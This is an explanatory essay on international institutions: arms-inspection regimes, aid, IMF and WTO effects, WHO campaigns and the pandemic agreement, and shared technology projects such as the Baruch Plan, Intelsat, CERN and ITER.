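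Governments have had several reasons for not requesting challenge inspections. The host can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site, and it may shield secrets unrelated to the inspection. A search that found nothing would embarrass the state that requested it, and that state might then face a demand for an inspection in return. The threat of a challenge inspection may still have deterred some cheating, but it did not deter Syria.

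### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise not to develop or stockpile biological weapons, but no agency checks whether they comply. A small support unit collects information that governments volunteer. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the suspect or an ally may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the leak until 1992.

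Governments spent six years negotiating a protocol on inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose its biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

Biological weapons are harder to inspect than nuclear ones, so the lack of inspectors may not fully explain the Soviet programme. A laboratory can grow a dangerous stock from a small sample in weeks, often with equipment that also makes vaccines. There is no biological equivalent of 8 kg of plutonium, whose loss would show up in the accounts. Inspectors might have made the Soviet programme riskier to run, but they could easily have missed parts of it.

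### Has the NPT reduced the number of weapons programmes?

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many officials expected in the 1960s. Of these, only North Korea joined the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state and then built them. But a government with no interest in the bomb gives up little by joining, so this record could reflect which states chose to join rather than the treaty's effect on them.

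Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to allow for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated each government's support for limits on nuclear weapons from its commitments to other nuclear agreements, then compared NPT members with non-members that had similar attitudes. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, which suggests that the treaty itself made a difference.

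The result depends on how well those other agreements reveal a government's intentions. If a government privately decides that it does not want a bomb and joins the NPT for that reason, the method may count the effect of that decision as an effect of the treaty. The study also measures the effect of the treaty as a whole, so it cannot separate the effect of inspectors from that of the promise itself or the help that members receive.

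The IAEA gives its members technical aid with peaceful uses of nuclear technology, from cancer treatment to uranium processing, and some of this aid may have encouraged weapons programmes. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) that states which received aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. Such aid trains people in skills that a weapons programme needs. But governments that already wanted a bomb would also ask for this aid, which may partly explain the link.

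The two studies are compatible, because the NPT could reduce weapons programmes overall even if one kind of aid encourages a few. They suggest that the agency should be more careful when it helps states with the nuclear fuel cycle than when it helps hospitals.

### When inspection reveals too much

An arms agreement needs enough inspection to show that each side is complying. But the same inspection may show an enemy where to strike or how weak the inspected state is. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main obstacle to arms control. If one state needs more inspection to be reassured than the other can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even though both would save money by arming less.

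Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War. They estimate that these rivalries account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Three cases cannot show that the trade-off explains most failures of arms control, since rivals may also fail to agree because each wants to be stronger than the other.

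Iraq had reason to fear that inspections could help other states attack it. By 1999 American newspapers were reporting that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services. American and British aircraft had bombed buildings belonging to those services in December 1998. But Iraq had obstructed inspectors long before then, when it did have weapons to hide, so fear of attack was not its only motive.

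The trade-off is weaker where a treaty limits something the other side can count from a distance. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile launchers. Each could see the other's launchers by satellite, so neither had to let inspectors into its bases. The NPT also places a relatively small burden on a state with only civilian reactors, because the state's accounts of its nuclear material reveal few military secrets.

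Iran now argues that inspection would endanger it. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that normal safeguards would conflict with its "essential security considerations". La Nouvelle Tribune reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister suspected the agency of wanting to find out how well American weapons had worked. At the end of November, Iran's nuclear chief objected to inspections as long as the agency refused to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

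This fear is plausible at Natanz or Fordow, where a survey of the damage could help plan the next strike. It is a weaker excuse elsewhere. Besides Bushehr, the IAEA listed ten declared facilities that the June 2025 strikes had not damaged, and inspectors had no access to those either.

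## Have the World Bank, the IMF, the WHO and the trade regime improved lives in poorer countries?

The WHO's smallpox campaign clearly improved lives in poorer countries by ending a disease that had been killing about two million people a year, most of them in those countries. Development aid and the trade regime have probably helped too, although economists disagree about how much. They also disagree about whether IMF loans raise or lower growth, because it is hard to know how a country in crisis would have done without one.

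### How the World Bank grades its projects

The World Bank lends to governments for projects such as roads, schools and power stations. When a project closes, Bank staff write a completion report and propose ratings. The Independent Evaluation Group, which answers to the Bank's board rather than to its management, then checks the report. This is usually a desk review, according to the group's *World Bank Project Ratings*, but some projects later get a full evaluation, whose ratings replace the earlier ones.

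The outcome rating covers whether a project's objectives were relevant and how fully and efficiently it achieved them. It has six grades, from highly unsatisfactory to highly satisfactory. Of the projects that closed in the 2023 financial year, 84 per cent got at least "moderately satisfactory", up from 68 per cent in 2013, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2024* (2024). Most of the improvement came before 2020.

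The 84 per cent reflects how evaluators judged projects against their own objectives, not whether the projects made people better off. A modest project can therefore score higher than an ambitious one that did more good. Evaluators also do not normally compare the places that got a project with similar places that did not. The data are often poor too, and evaluators rated monitoring as inadequate in more than a third of projects.

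The figure may also fall a little, because evaluators had not finished assessing all the 2023 projects, and those with early reports tend to get better ratings. But between 2020 and 2023, the share of closing projects in countries that had recently been fragile or at war rose from 31 to 37 per cent. Projects there usually get lower ratings, so a flat average could hide some improvement.

Ratings are more useful for comparing projects with each other. Dan Honig's *Navigation by Judgment* (2018) compared over 14,000 projects from nine aid agencies, including the World Bank. Some agencies rate projects more generously than others, so Honig looked at how much each agency's ratings dropped as conditions in a country became less predictable. They dropped more at agencies that tightly controlled their field staff than at those that let field staff use their own judgement.

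Discretion helped most where head office could not easily measure the results. A firm target works well for building 50 kilometres of road, because an official in Washington can check whether the road exists. It is much harder to check from there whether a finance ministry has become more competent. If head office counts training sessions instead, staff will hold them even if people learn little.

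Honig did not find that discretion was better everywhere. Agencies that trust their field staff may also hire better people, which would explain part of his result. Still, the finding suggests that a board that demands numerical targets for everything may get worse work in the countries that most need help.

### Does aid make countries grow faster?

Donors give more aid to countries that are poor or in trouble, so a simple comparison can make aid look harmful. *The Effect of Aid on Growth* (Galiani, Knack and colleagues, 2017) avoids this problem by using a rule at IDA, the World Bank's arm for the poorest countries. Since 1987, eligibility for IDA's cheap loans has depended partly on whether a country's income per person is below a threshold. The NBER's *Does Foreign Aid Spur Recipient Countries' Growth?* explains that other large donors tend to follow the Bank's lead. A country whose income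 rises just above the threshold can therefore lose a lot of aid.

Thirty-five countries crossed the threshold between 1987 and 2010, and their aid fell by about 59 per cent on average as a share of national income. Galiani and colleagues used that fall to estimate that extra aid worth 1 per cent of national income raised growth per person by about 0.35 percentage points a year. At those rates, a country that had been getting aid worth 5 per cent of its national income would lose aid worth about 3 per cent after crossing, and its annual growth would slow by about 1 percentage point. An earlier version of the paper traced most of the effect to investment in physical assets such as buildings and machinery.

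Countries could cross the threshold after a few unusually good years, in which case growth would probably slow even if aid continued, and that slowdown would be mistaken for an effect of losing aid. Galiani and colleagues tested for this, for example by smoothing out short booms in income, and the result held.

Other studies have been less encouraging. In *Aid and Growth* (2008), Raghuram Rajan and Arvind Subramanian found no reliable effect of aid on growth. They used mainly colonial history and population to predict how much aid each country would get, and critics have pointed out that population may affect growth in other ways. The evidence from the income threshold is more convincing, but it covers only countries that were doing well enough to cross the threshold, so it tells us little about aid to places like Somalia. It also measures aid from all donors together, so the World Bank can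 take only part of the credit.

### Do IMF loans help countries in crisis?

A government usually goes to the IMF when it is running out of foreign currency to pay for imports and debts. The IMF lends in instalments, and to get each one the government has to meet conditions such as cutting its deficit or ending a fuel subsidy.

If a borrower's economy shrinks by 4 per cent but would have shrunk by 6 per cent without its loan, the loan raised growth by 2 points. Comparing the borrower with neighbours that are not in crisis and grew by 3 per cent would wrongly suggest that the loan lowered growth by 7 points. Researchers can allow for measurable differences, such as debt and currency reserves. It is much harder to allow for a government's competence and seriousness about reform, which affect both its growth and its chances of getting a loan.

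In *The Effect of IMF Programs on Economic Growth* (2000), Adam Przeworski and James Vreeland estimated that countries grew about 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly while under an IMF programme. Countries grew faster after leaving, but no faster than if they had never taken part. Because a programme requires both the government and the IMF to agree, the researchers modelled each side's decision separately and used the results to correct for unmeasured traits that might affect both participation and growth.

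Robert Barro and Jong-Wha Lee used a different correction in *IMF Programs: Who Is Chosen and What Are the Effects?* (2005). They used factors that affect a country's chance of a loan but should not affect its growth directly. Countries got more IMF lending if they had bigger quotas, more nationals on the IMF's staff, or closer ties to the United States and the main European powers. They found that the extra lending reduced growth.

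However, the method mostly measures the effect of loans that countries got because of their political connections. Those could easily be the worst loans the IMF makes, especially as politically favoured borrowers tend to get easier terms. Close ties to the United States may also affect growth in other ways, such as through trade, which would make the estimate wrong.

Muhammet Bas and Randall Stone reached the opposite conclusion in *Adverse Selection and Growth under IMF Programs* (2014). In their model, the government and the IMF each anticipate what the other will do. They found that the governments keenest to borrow had the worst growth prospects and that, after allowing for this, IMF programmes raised growth on average.

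The three studies disagree partly because they cover different loans. Przeworski and Vreeland's data end in 1990, so they include the debt crisis of the 1980s but none of the later lending to former communist countries. A bigger reason is that each study relies on assumptions about unmeasured differences between governments that borrow and those that don't. The loans deserve more credit if the borrowing governments are worse than the measured data suggest, and less if they are unusually committed to reform. The data cannot show which is true, so the estimated effect of the loans depends heavily on the model.

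More recent studies examine the effects of loan conditions rather than the effect of having a loan. Thomas Stubbs, Alexander Kentikelenis and colleagues studied sixteen West African countries in *The Impact of IMF Conditionality on Government Health Expenditure* (2017). They found that each extra binding condition was associated with a fall of about 0.25 per cent in government health spending per person. This is a small effect for one condition, but programmes often have dozens.

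Governments in deeper trouble also tend to get more conditions, so estimates of the conditions' effects need to correct for this too. In *How to Evaluate the Effects of IMF Conditionality* (2020), Stubbs, Kentikelenis and colleagues suggest using changes in the IMF's finances. When the IMF has many borrowers and money is tight, it tends to attach more conditions to everybody's loans, for reasons that have little to do with any one country. Their method compares how this affects countries that usually get many conditions with how it affects those that usually get few.

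In *Poverty, Inequality, and the International Monetary Fund* (2022), Stubbs, Kentikelenis, Rebecca Ray and Kevin Gallagher studied the budget cuts the IMF required in up to 79 countries between 2002 and 2018. Stricter cuts were associated with more poverty, and with more inequality for up to two years. The richest tenth's share of income rose and everyone else's fell.

These findings don't contradict Bas and Stone, because an economy can grow while its poorest people lose out. But a government that refuses the IMF's cuts may have to make even harsher ones when its money runs out, and no study can directly observe what would have happened without the loan. Much of the evidence on conditions also comes from one group of researchers. This evidence is a good reason for the IMF to protect health spending in its programmes, but not for a country in crisis to refuse a loan.

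### How the WHO eradicated smallpox

Smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it. In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the WHO eradicate it worldwide, and the World Health Assembly, the WHO's plenary, agreed the next year. The Assembly provided almost no money for several years because the WHO was already trying to eradicate malaria.

In 1966 the World Health Assembly considered spending $2.4 million a year on a serious campaign to eradicate smallpox. Several rich countries did not want to pay higher dues, and the Director-General, Marcelino Candau, doubted that eradication was possible. The budget needed a two-thirds majority and passed with two votes to spare. Each state had one vote, so poor countries with smallpox had as much say as rich ones without it. If votes had been weighted by contributions, the budget might well have failed.

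When the campaign began in 1967, smallpox was still spreading within 31 countries. The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of people in each country, but in crowded places the disease could keep spreading among the rest.

A shortage of vaccine led to a better method. In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor working in eastern Nigeria, did not have enough to vaccinate everybody. He asked missionaries with radios to report cases, and his team vaccinated the people around each one. The outbreak stopped, although most people in the area had not had the vaccine. The campaign gradually adopted this approach, known as surveillance and ring vaccination:

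1. Search for cases, from house to house if necessary, and reward people who report one.
2. Isolate the patient.
3. Find everyone the patient may have infected.
4. Vaccinate them and the people living around them.
5. Keep watching the area until no new cases appear.

Ring vaccination works because smallpox spreads fairly slowly and the vaccine can protect people even a few days after exposure. It also needs far less vaccine than vaccinating a whole country.

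The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of smallpox vaccine. The United States paid for a campaign in about twenty countries in West and Central Africa and sent many of the experts, including Donald Henderson, who ran the programme from Geneva. The two governments were rivals in almost everything else, but neither had anything to lose from ending smallpox.

India had a severe smallpox epidemic in 1974, and health workers there searched about a hundred million homes. The last person to catch the disease naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, who fell ill in October 1977 and survived. A laboratory leak in Birmingham killed one person in 1978. The World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

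The smallpox campaign cost about $300 million from 1967, and the affected countries paid roughly two-thirds of it. That is about $150 for each person smallpox was killing in a single year, and the benefit has continued since. Rich countries also recovered their money quickly because they could stop vaccinating.

Many countries had eliminated smallpox on their own before 1967, and others would surely have followed. But as long as the disease survived anywhere, travellers could bring it back. The WHO's main contribution was to organise the work in the last few countries, several of which were very poor or at war.

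### Why the same approach failed against malaria

The Assembly had launched its malaria campaign in 1955. It relied mainly on spraying the insides of houses with the insecticide DDT to kill mosquitoes. This worked for a time and saved a great many lives. Malaria disappeared from much of Europe and several countries elsewhere. Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, recorded 17 cases in 1963. It then cut back on spraying, and by 1969 it had more than half a million cases. That year the Assembly accepted that many countries could not eradicate malaria in the near future. The campaign had hardly reached most of tropical Africa, where the disease was worst.

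| | Smallpox | Malaria |
|---|---|---|
| How it spreads | From person to person | Through mosquitoes |
| Finding the infected | Easy, because of the rash | Hard, because many have no symptoms |
| Protection available in the 1960s | One vaccination lasted for years | Spraying, which workers had to keep repeating |
| Resistance | None | Mosquitoes to DDT, parasites to drugs |

The WHO ran both campaigns with the same members and voting rules, so those cannot explain why only one succeeded. The outcomes differed mainly because the diseases did, but the way the WHO ran the campaigns probably mattered too. The malaria staff gave countries a detailed plan and expected them to follow it, while the smallpox staff changed their method when they found a better one. That fits Honig's finding about discretion, though two campaigns are weak evidence.

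### What the WHO could and could not do about Covid-19

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every state, require governments to tell the WHO about dangerous outbreaks. But the WHO can't enter a country without permission or punish a government that hides information. In January 2020 it depended on what China chose to reveal about the new coronavirus, and Chinese officials were slow to share the virus's genetic sequence and to admit that the virus was spreading between people.

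The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, a week after its expert committee had split on the question. A panel led by Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and Helen Clark, two former heads of government, thought it could have done so by 22 January. The panel's report, *COVID-19: Make It the Last Pandemic* (2021), criticised governments at least as strongly, as many did little in February despite the warning. So an earlier declaration might not have achieved much. The WHO also made mistakes of its own. In March it told the public that Covid-19 was not airborne, and it was slow to correct this.

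COVAX, a scheme the WHO ran with other health bodies, was supposed to share vaccines fairly. It planned to supply two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half, because rich countries had bought most of the early supply and India, its main source, had banned exports. Watson and colleagues estimated in *Global Impact of the First Year of COVID-19 Vaccination* (2022) that vaccines would have prevented about 45 per cent more deaths in low-income countries if each country had met COVAX's target of vaccinating a fifth of its people.

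UN Geneva (2025) puts the number of Covid-19 deaths at about seven million, which is roughly what governments reported. The WHO estimates nearly 15 million deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone, based on how many more people died than usual.

### A pandemic agreement without its central part

The failure to share vaccines was one of the main reasons for negotiating a new treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement. After three years of talks, most delegates wanted to adopt it by consensus, but Slovakia insisted on a vote in committee, as Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Assembly adopts the Pandemic Agreement* (2025) recounts. The committee approved it by 124 votes to none, and 11 countries, including Italy, Poland and Russia, abstained. The full Assembly adopted the agreement by consensus the next day, 20 May 2025.

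The vote was less decisive than it looks because the delegates had put off the hardest part, an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would give the WHO 20 per cent of the vaccines, tests and treatments they were making during a pandemic, at least half of it free. Governments cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex, and the agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

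WHO member states missed their first deadline, May 2026, and gave themselves another year, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). They mainly disagree about who can get the pathogen sequences and on what terms. The Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want to allow anonymous use. Developing countries reply that nobody could then tell which company had used a sequence, so nobody could make it share the resulting vaccine. They want users to sign enforceable contracts first.

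The African countries have gone further and proposed a "federated model" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Samples and data would stay with the country or region that collected them. A manufacturer would need an agreement with that country or region to see them, plus a contract with the WHO on sharing the benefits.

Companies may be able to get the sequences some other way, which weakens the developing countries' bargaining position. Pakistan replies that having a sequence available somewhere is no substitute for quick, legal and traceable access. It also argues that countries will share faster if they can see what they get in return. That seems right for a long-term system, but extra paperwork at the start of an outbreak could cause delays. The smallpox campaign never had this problem, because donors gave the vaccine away and nobody had to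 negotiate what countries would get in return for information.

In October 2026 negotiators were still discussing basic matters such as which pathogens the annex should cover and what laboratories should do, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, they reported significant progress and planned three more sessions between January and March 2027 (Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, 2026). They still hope to finish by the Assembly of May 2027.

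Developing countries could probably win the two-thirds majority needed to adopt the annex they want, but this would do them little good. The agreement will bind only the governments that ratify it, and most vaccine companies are in countries that could refuse to. The United States, where many of these companies are based, has left the WHO.

### Does the WTO increase trade?

Members of GATT promised to limit their tariffs and to treat all other members equally, as do members of the WTO, which replaced it in 1995. Until 2004 most economists assumed that these promises increased trade.

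Andrew Rose tested the idea in *Do We Really Know That the WTO Increases Trade?* (2004), using some fifty years of data on 175 countries. He used a "gravity" model, in which two countries trade more if their economies are large and less if they are far apart:

expected trade = constant × (GDP of A × GDP of B) / distance

The full model also accounts for factors such as a common language or border. Relative to the model's predictions, Rose found that pairs of GATT or WTO members traded hardly any more than pairs of countries outside the system. He did find that the special low tariffs rich countries offer to poorer ones had a strong effect on trade.

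Judith Goldstein, Douglas Rivers and Michael Tomz objected in *Institutions in International Relations* (2007) that Rose had wrongly counted some GATT participants as outsiders. Many colonies had rights and duties under GATT through the countries that ruled them. Newly independent states could keep these for a time without formally joining, and some other countries took part provisionally. Counting countries with GATT's benefits as outsiders makes its effect on trade look too small. When Goldstein, Rivers and Tomz counted them as participants, they found that GATT had increased trade substantially.

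For most of GATT's history, developing countries could join without cutting their tariffs much, while rich countries kept protecting farming and clothing, where poor countries had the most to sell. In *The WTO Promotes Trade, Strongly but Unevenly* (2007), Arvind Subramanian and Shang-Jin Wei found large increases in trade where governments had lowered barriers, and little or none where they had not. Rose's average had combined both cases.

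Newer studies argue that comparing a country's imports from WTO members with its imports from non-members misses much of the effect of joining. Suppose a country joins and lowers its tariffs for everybody, and its imports from a member and from a non-member both rise from 100 to 150. Membership then seems to have had no effect. But people in the country are now buying more foreign goods and fewer domestic ones, so the effect does appear when imports are compared with domestic sales.

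Larch, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the trade effects of GATT/WTO membership*, made that comparison with data on 186 countries from 1980 to 2016. They estimate that membership increased trade between members by 139 per cent and trade between members and non-members by 72 per cent, not counting knock-on effects on prices and incomes. Their estimates in a 2019 draft were 171 and 88 per cent, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the data and method. Two of the four researchers work for the WTO.

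*Does the GATT/WTO promote trade?*, subtitled "After all, Rose was right", disagrees. It warns that countries may join when their trade is already about to grow, and that the standard correction, which compares each pair of countries with itself over time, does not fully remove this problem. The problem also applies to the large estimates, because a government that joins the WTO has often decided to open its economy anyway. The case for a positive effect is stronger now than it was in 2004, but the 139 per cent estimate may partly reflect those decisions.

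More trade does not always make poor people better off, since cheap imports can put local farmers and factories out of business. Man-Keung Tang and Shang-Jin Wei studied growth rather than trade in *The Value of Making Commitments Externally* (2009). Countries that joined the trade regime after tough negotiations grew faster for about five years, while those that joined on easy terms did not. The gains were larger in badly governed countries, perhaps because investors trusted a government's promise more when it was made to the WTO. That trust depends on other members being able to enforce the promise, which has become harder since the United States blocked the WTO's appeals court.

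## How have states shared control of a new technology?

States have found it easier to build something new together than to give up control of something they already had. In 1946 the United States proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under international ownership, and the plan had failed within a year. In 1964 the United States and its allies founded Intelsat, an organisation whose satellite system reached every continent by 1969. Later shared projects have had mixed results.

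### The Baruch Plan: one owner for all dangerous work

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to limit atomic energy to peaceful uses. Only the United States had atomic bombs. Its delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the Commission on 14 June. His speech, reprinted as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would:

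- own or manage all nuclear work that could threaten world security, including every plant that made dangerous amounts of bomb material;
- license and inspect safer work, such as research reactors;
- do its own research, with a monopoly on research into atomic explosives, so that it would know what cheating looked like.

The Authority's ownership was meant to simplify inspection. If only the Authority may run enrichment plants, anyone else's plant is a violation, and inspectors don't have to work out what it is for, as they would if governments were allowed to run such plants.

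This idea came from a group of consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who thought that inspection alone would not be enough. They also wanted to spread the Authority's plants among several countries, so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing the ones on its territory.

Baruch's main addition was a rule that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto punishment for breaking the atomic agreement. He warned that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, leaving little time for debate.

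The scheme also depended on doubtful technical assumptions, so even with full agreement the Authority would have had a harder job than its designers thought. The consultants believed that "denaturing" nuclear fuel would make it very hard to use in a bomb while still letting it run a reactor, so governments could hold it safely. According to a 1972 congressional study, available from GovInfo, nobody had demonstrated this in practice 25 years later. The consultants also expected the Authority to be able to manage the world's uranium, but prospectors later found it in unexpected places.

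### Who should disarm first?

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June with his own plan. According to a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), he proposed that states ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. The two plans shared some steps but put them in roughly the opposite order.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | A survey of uranium and other raw materials in every country | A treaty banning atomic weapons |
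| Next | The Authority takes over dangerous work in stages | Owners destroy their bombs within three months |
| Last | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of those it has | Governments settle the details of inspection and sanctions |

The order of steps in each plan put one side at risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium and let foreigners into its territory while the United States still had its bombs. The United States could then have backed out with little loss, which Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call a "hidden U.S. veto". Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anybody could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. American officials were unwilling to do that while their conventional forces were shrinking and Soviet troops remained in Europe,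 according to a US Energy Department history on the OSTI website.

Smaller steps might have helped. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, had suggested starting with exchanges of basic science, gradually adding inspections, and finally converting the bombs to peaceful uses. But some concessions are hard to divide into steps or to reverse. Once a government has shown others where its mines and laboratories are, it cannot take the information back. Coe and Vaynman describe this problem in arms control generally.

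The public argument was mostly about the veto. On 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that Gromyko would accept majority decisions on routine inspection but not on sanctions. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the plan got no further.

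Kihss was too hopeful in calling the veto the only major disagreement, since Gromyko later described international ownership as "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". Zaidi and Dafoe also doubt that the veto was worth much, because the only real punishment for a great power would have been the threat of war, with or without a vote.

A better order of steps would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. In August 1945, Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables showing that he approved a Soviet proposal for permanent inspection bodies in November 1946, but only after the Americans had criticised his government for saying nothing about international control. Gromyko wrote decades later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and did not expect Truman to give up his. Zaidi and Dafoe think that by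 mid-1946 American officials were negotiating only for propaganda.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. When governments founded the IAEA in 1957, they left nuclear plants under national control and gave the agency the more limited job of checking some of them.

### Intelsat: how the United States kept a majority

By the early 1960s the United States had a large lead in communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it could have built a system alone, but it chose to work with other countries because it wanted a victory over the Soviet Union in the space race and influence in developing countries. American officials also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly serving mainly rich countries.

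In 1962 the US Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company with three directors chosen by the President. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed an interim agreement founding Intelsat. Members paid for the satellites, owned them jointly and voted in proportion to their "quotas", which were based on their expected use of the system. The negotiators estimated use from long-distance telephone traffic, including domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres. Counting these domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, raised the American share.

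The annex to the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (HMSO, 1966) lists nineteen founding members. Britain had the largest European quota, at 8.4 per cent, followed by France and West Germany at 6.1 per cent each. New members could take up to 17 per cent in total, and existing members' quotas would shrink in proportion.

| Votes (per cent) | At the start | If newcomers took the full 17 per cent |
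|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Canada (3.75), Australia (2.75) and Japan (2.0) | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| European members | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

Forethought gives the American share as 60.1 per cent, with a minimum of 50.5. The annex shows that the share started at 61.0 per cent, and it could fall to 83 per cent of that, or 50.6. If the United States had started with 60.1 per cent, its share could have fallen to 49.9, which is less than a majority.

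The governing committee had to try for unanimity first. If that failed, a majority of the votes cast decided ordinary matters, so the United States could win alone. For fourteen kinds of decision, however, the members in favour needed a combined share of the vote at least 12.5 percentage points above the largest member's share. These decisions included the type of satellite, the main parts of the budget, charges to users, large contracts and launches.

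With the original quotas, such a decision needed:

61.0 + 12.5 = 73.5

The United States, Canada, Australia and Japan together had 69.5 points, 4 short of the threshold, so they needed the vote of at least one European country. Britain, France or West Germany alone would have been enough.

Some decisions had a time limit. If the committee had not agreed after 60 days on the satellites for global coverage, or on a budget item, contract or launch for the early stages of the system, the extra 12.5 points fell to 8.5. The total needed was then:

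61.0 + 8.5 = 69.5

The United States, Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that many votes. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions for two months but not block them permanently. The United States could not pass them alone, and the other members, with 39 per cent of the votes, could pass nothing without it.

Europe's position weakened as more countries joined. Once newcomers had about 4.4 per cent of the votes, they could in principle join Canada, Australia and Japan to supply the full 12.5 points. Europe had some protection against this, because the financial terms for a new member were one of the fourteen protected matters. These limits may seldom have mattered in practice, as the committee took most decisions unanimously.

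The United States also had influence through Comsat, which managed the system and cast the American votes. Comsat drafted the budget, recommended the type of satellite and chose most of the contractors. The agreement required it to look for the best equipment at the best price and, when bids were comparable, to spread the work among members in proportion to their quotas. Members could use inventions from the jointly funded work without paying royalties, which was valuable to European governments that wanted to catch up.

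### Why the United States accepted a smaller share later

European governments accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The agreement provided for a conference on permanent arrangements, and everyone expected Europe to have better technology and more bargaining power by then. The Americans were willing to give up later influence because the early decisions mattered most to them.

Intelsat's most important choice was which type of satellite to use. AT&T favoured satellites in lower orbits, which move across the sky, so ground stations have to track them. The American government wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Equator and can work with simpler ground stations. That made them more suitable for poor countries and for the American military. Once Intelsat had chosen geostationary satellites, the United States could accept losing some votes.

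States began negotiating Intelsat's permanent agreement in 1969, and it took effect in 1973. It capped the American share of the votes at 40 per cent, however much the United States used the system. It also created an assembly in which each state had one vote, though a board with weighted votes still ran the business. Comsat lost its role as manager by 1979.

Intelsat worked. It launched its first satellite in April 1965 and had global coverage in 1969, in time to carry the moon landing broadcast. The rival Soviet organisation, Intersputnik, did not start until 1971 and remained small. AT&T would probably have linked the United States and Europe at least as quickly, so Intelsat deserves more credit for reaching poorer countries than for satellite communication itself.

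Intelsat was also an easy case because European governments considered building a rival system but lacked the technology. Europe had no satellite launcher of its own until 1979. Forethought sees Intelsat as a possible model for an international AI project, but a partner that could build its own AI system would have less reason to accept a permanent American majority.

Intelsat's near-monopoly ended as countries set up domestic satellites in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s, and as fibre-optic cables took over telephone calls in the 1990s. Competition in rich countries forced it to cut its prices, and its rules required it to offer the same prices in poor countries, where it could have charged much more. After the Cold War, the United States also had less reason to use subsidies to win goodwill. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

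### CERN: equal votes on work with no military use

Twelve European governments founded CERN, a laboratory for particle physics near Geneva, in 1954. Each member has one vote, although richer members pay more, and most decisions need only a simple majority.

Large countries could accept equal votes at CERN because they had little to lose. Its founding treaty rules out work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to publish its results. An outvoted government may have to pay for a machine it did not want, but it does not risk a neighbour getting a weapon. Members can also stay out of some supplementary programmes.

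CERN's member states have equal votes, but those that contribute more money can still have more influence. In June 1994, seventeen of the nineteen members were ready to approve the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's most expensive machine. Germany and Britain, two of the largest contributors, delayed approval until France and Switzerland, which host the laboratory, agreed to pay more. CERN approved the collider that December, and physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012.

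Because of this openness, members do not get exclusive use of what they pay for. CERN gave the World Wide Web to everybody in 1993, including countries that had contributed nothing. Its members were happy with that, but might not have been if the invention had been useful mainly to armies.

### ITER: a veto for every partner

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. It is meant to show that fusing hydrogen nuclei can release much more energy than it takes to heat the fuel. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building the reactor together under an agreement they signed in 2006.

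ITER, the international fusion project, weights members' votes by their contributions. The EU has about 45 per cent of the vote and each other member about a tenth, according to Forethought's survey of voting rules. But members must agree unanimously on the budget, the choice of Director-General, changes in cost-sharing, new members and amendments. The weighted voting system also needed unanimous approval. On these matters, a member that pays about a tenth of the cost has the same veto as the EU, which pays nearly half.

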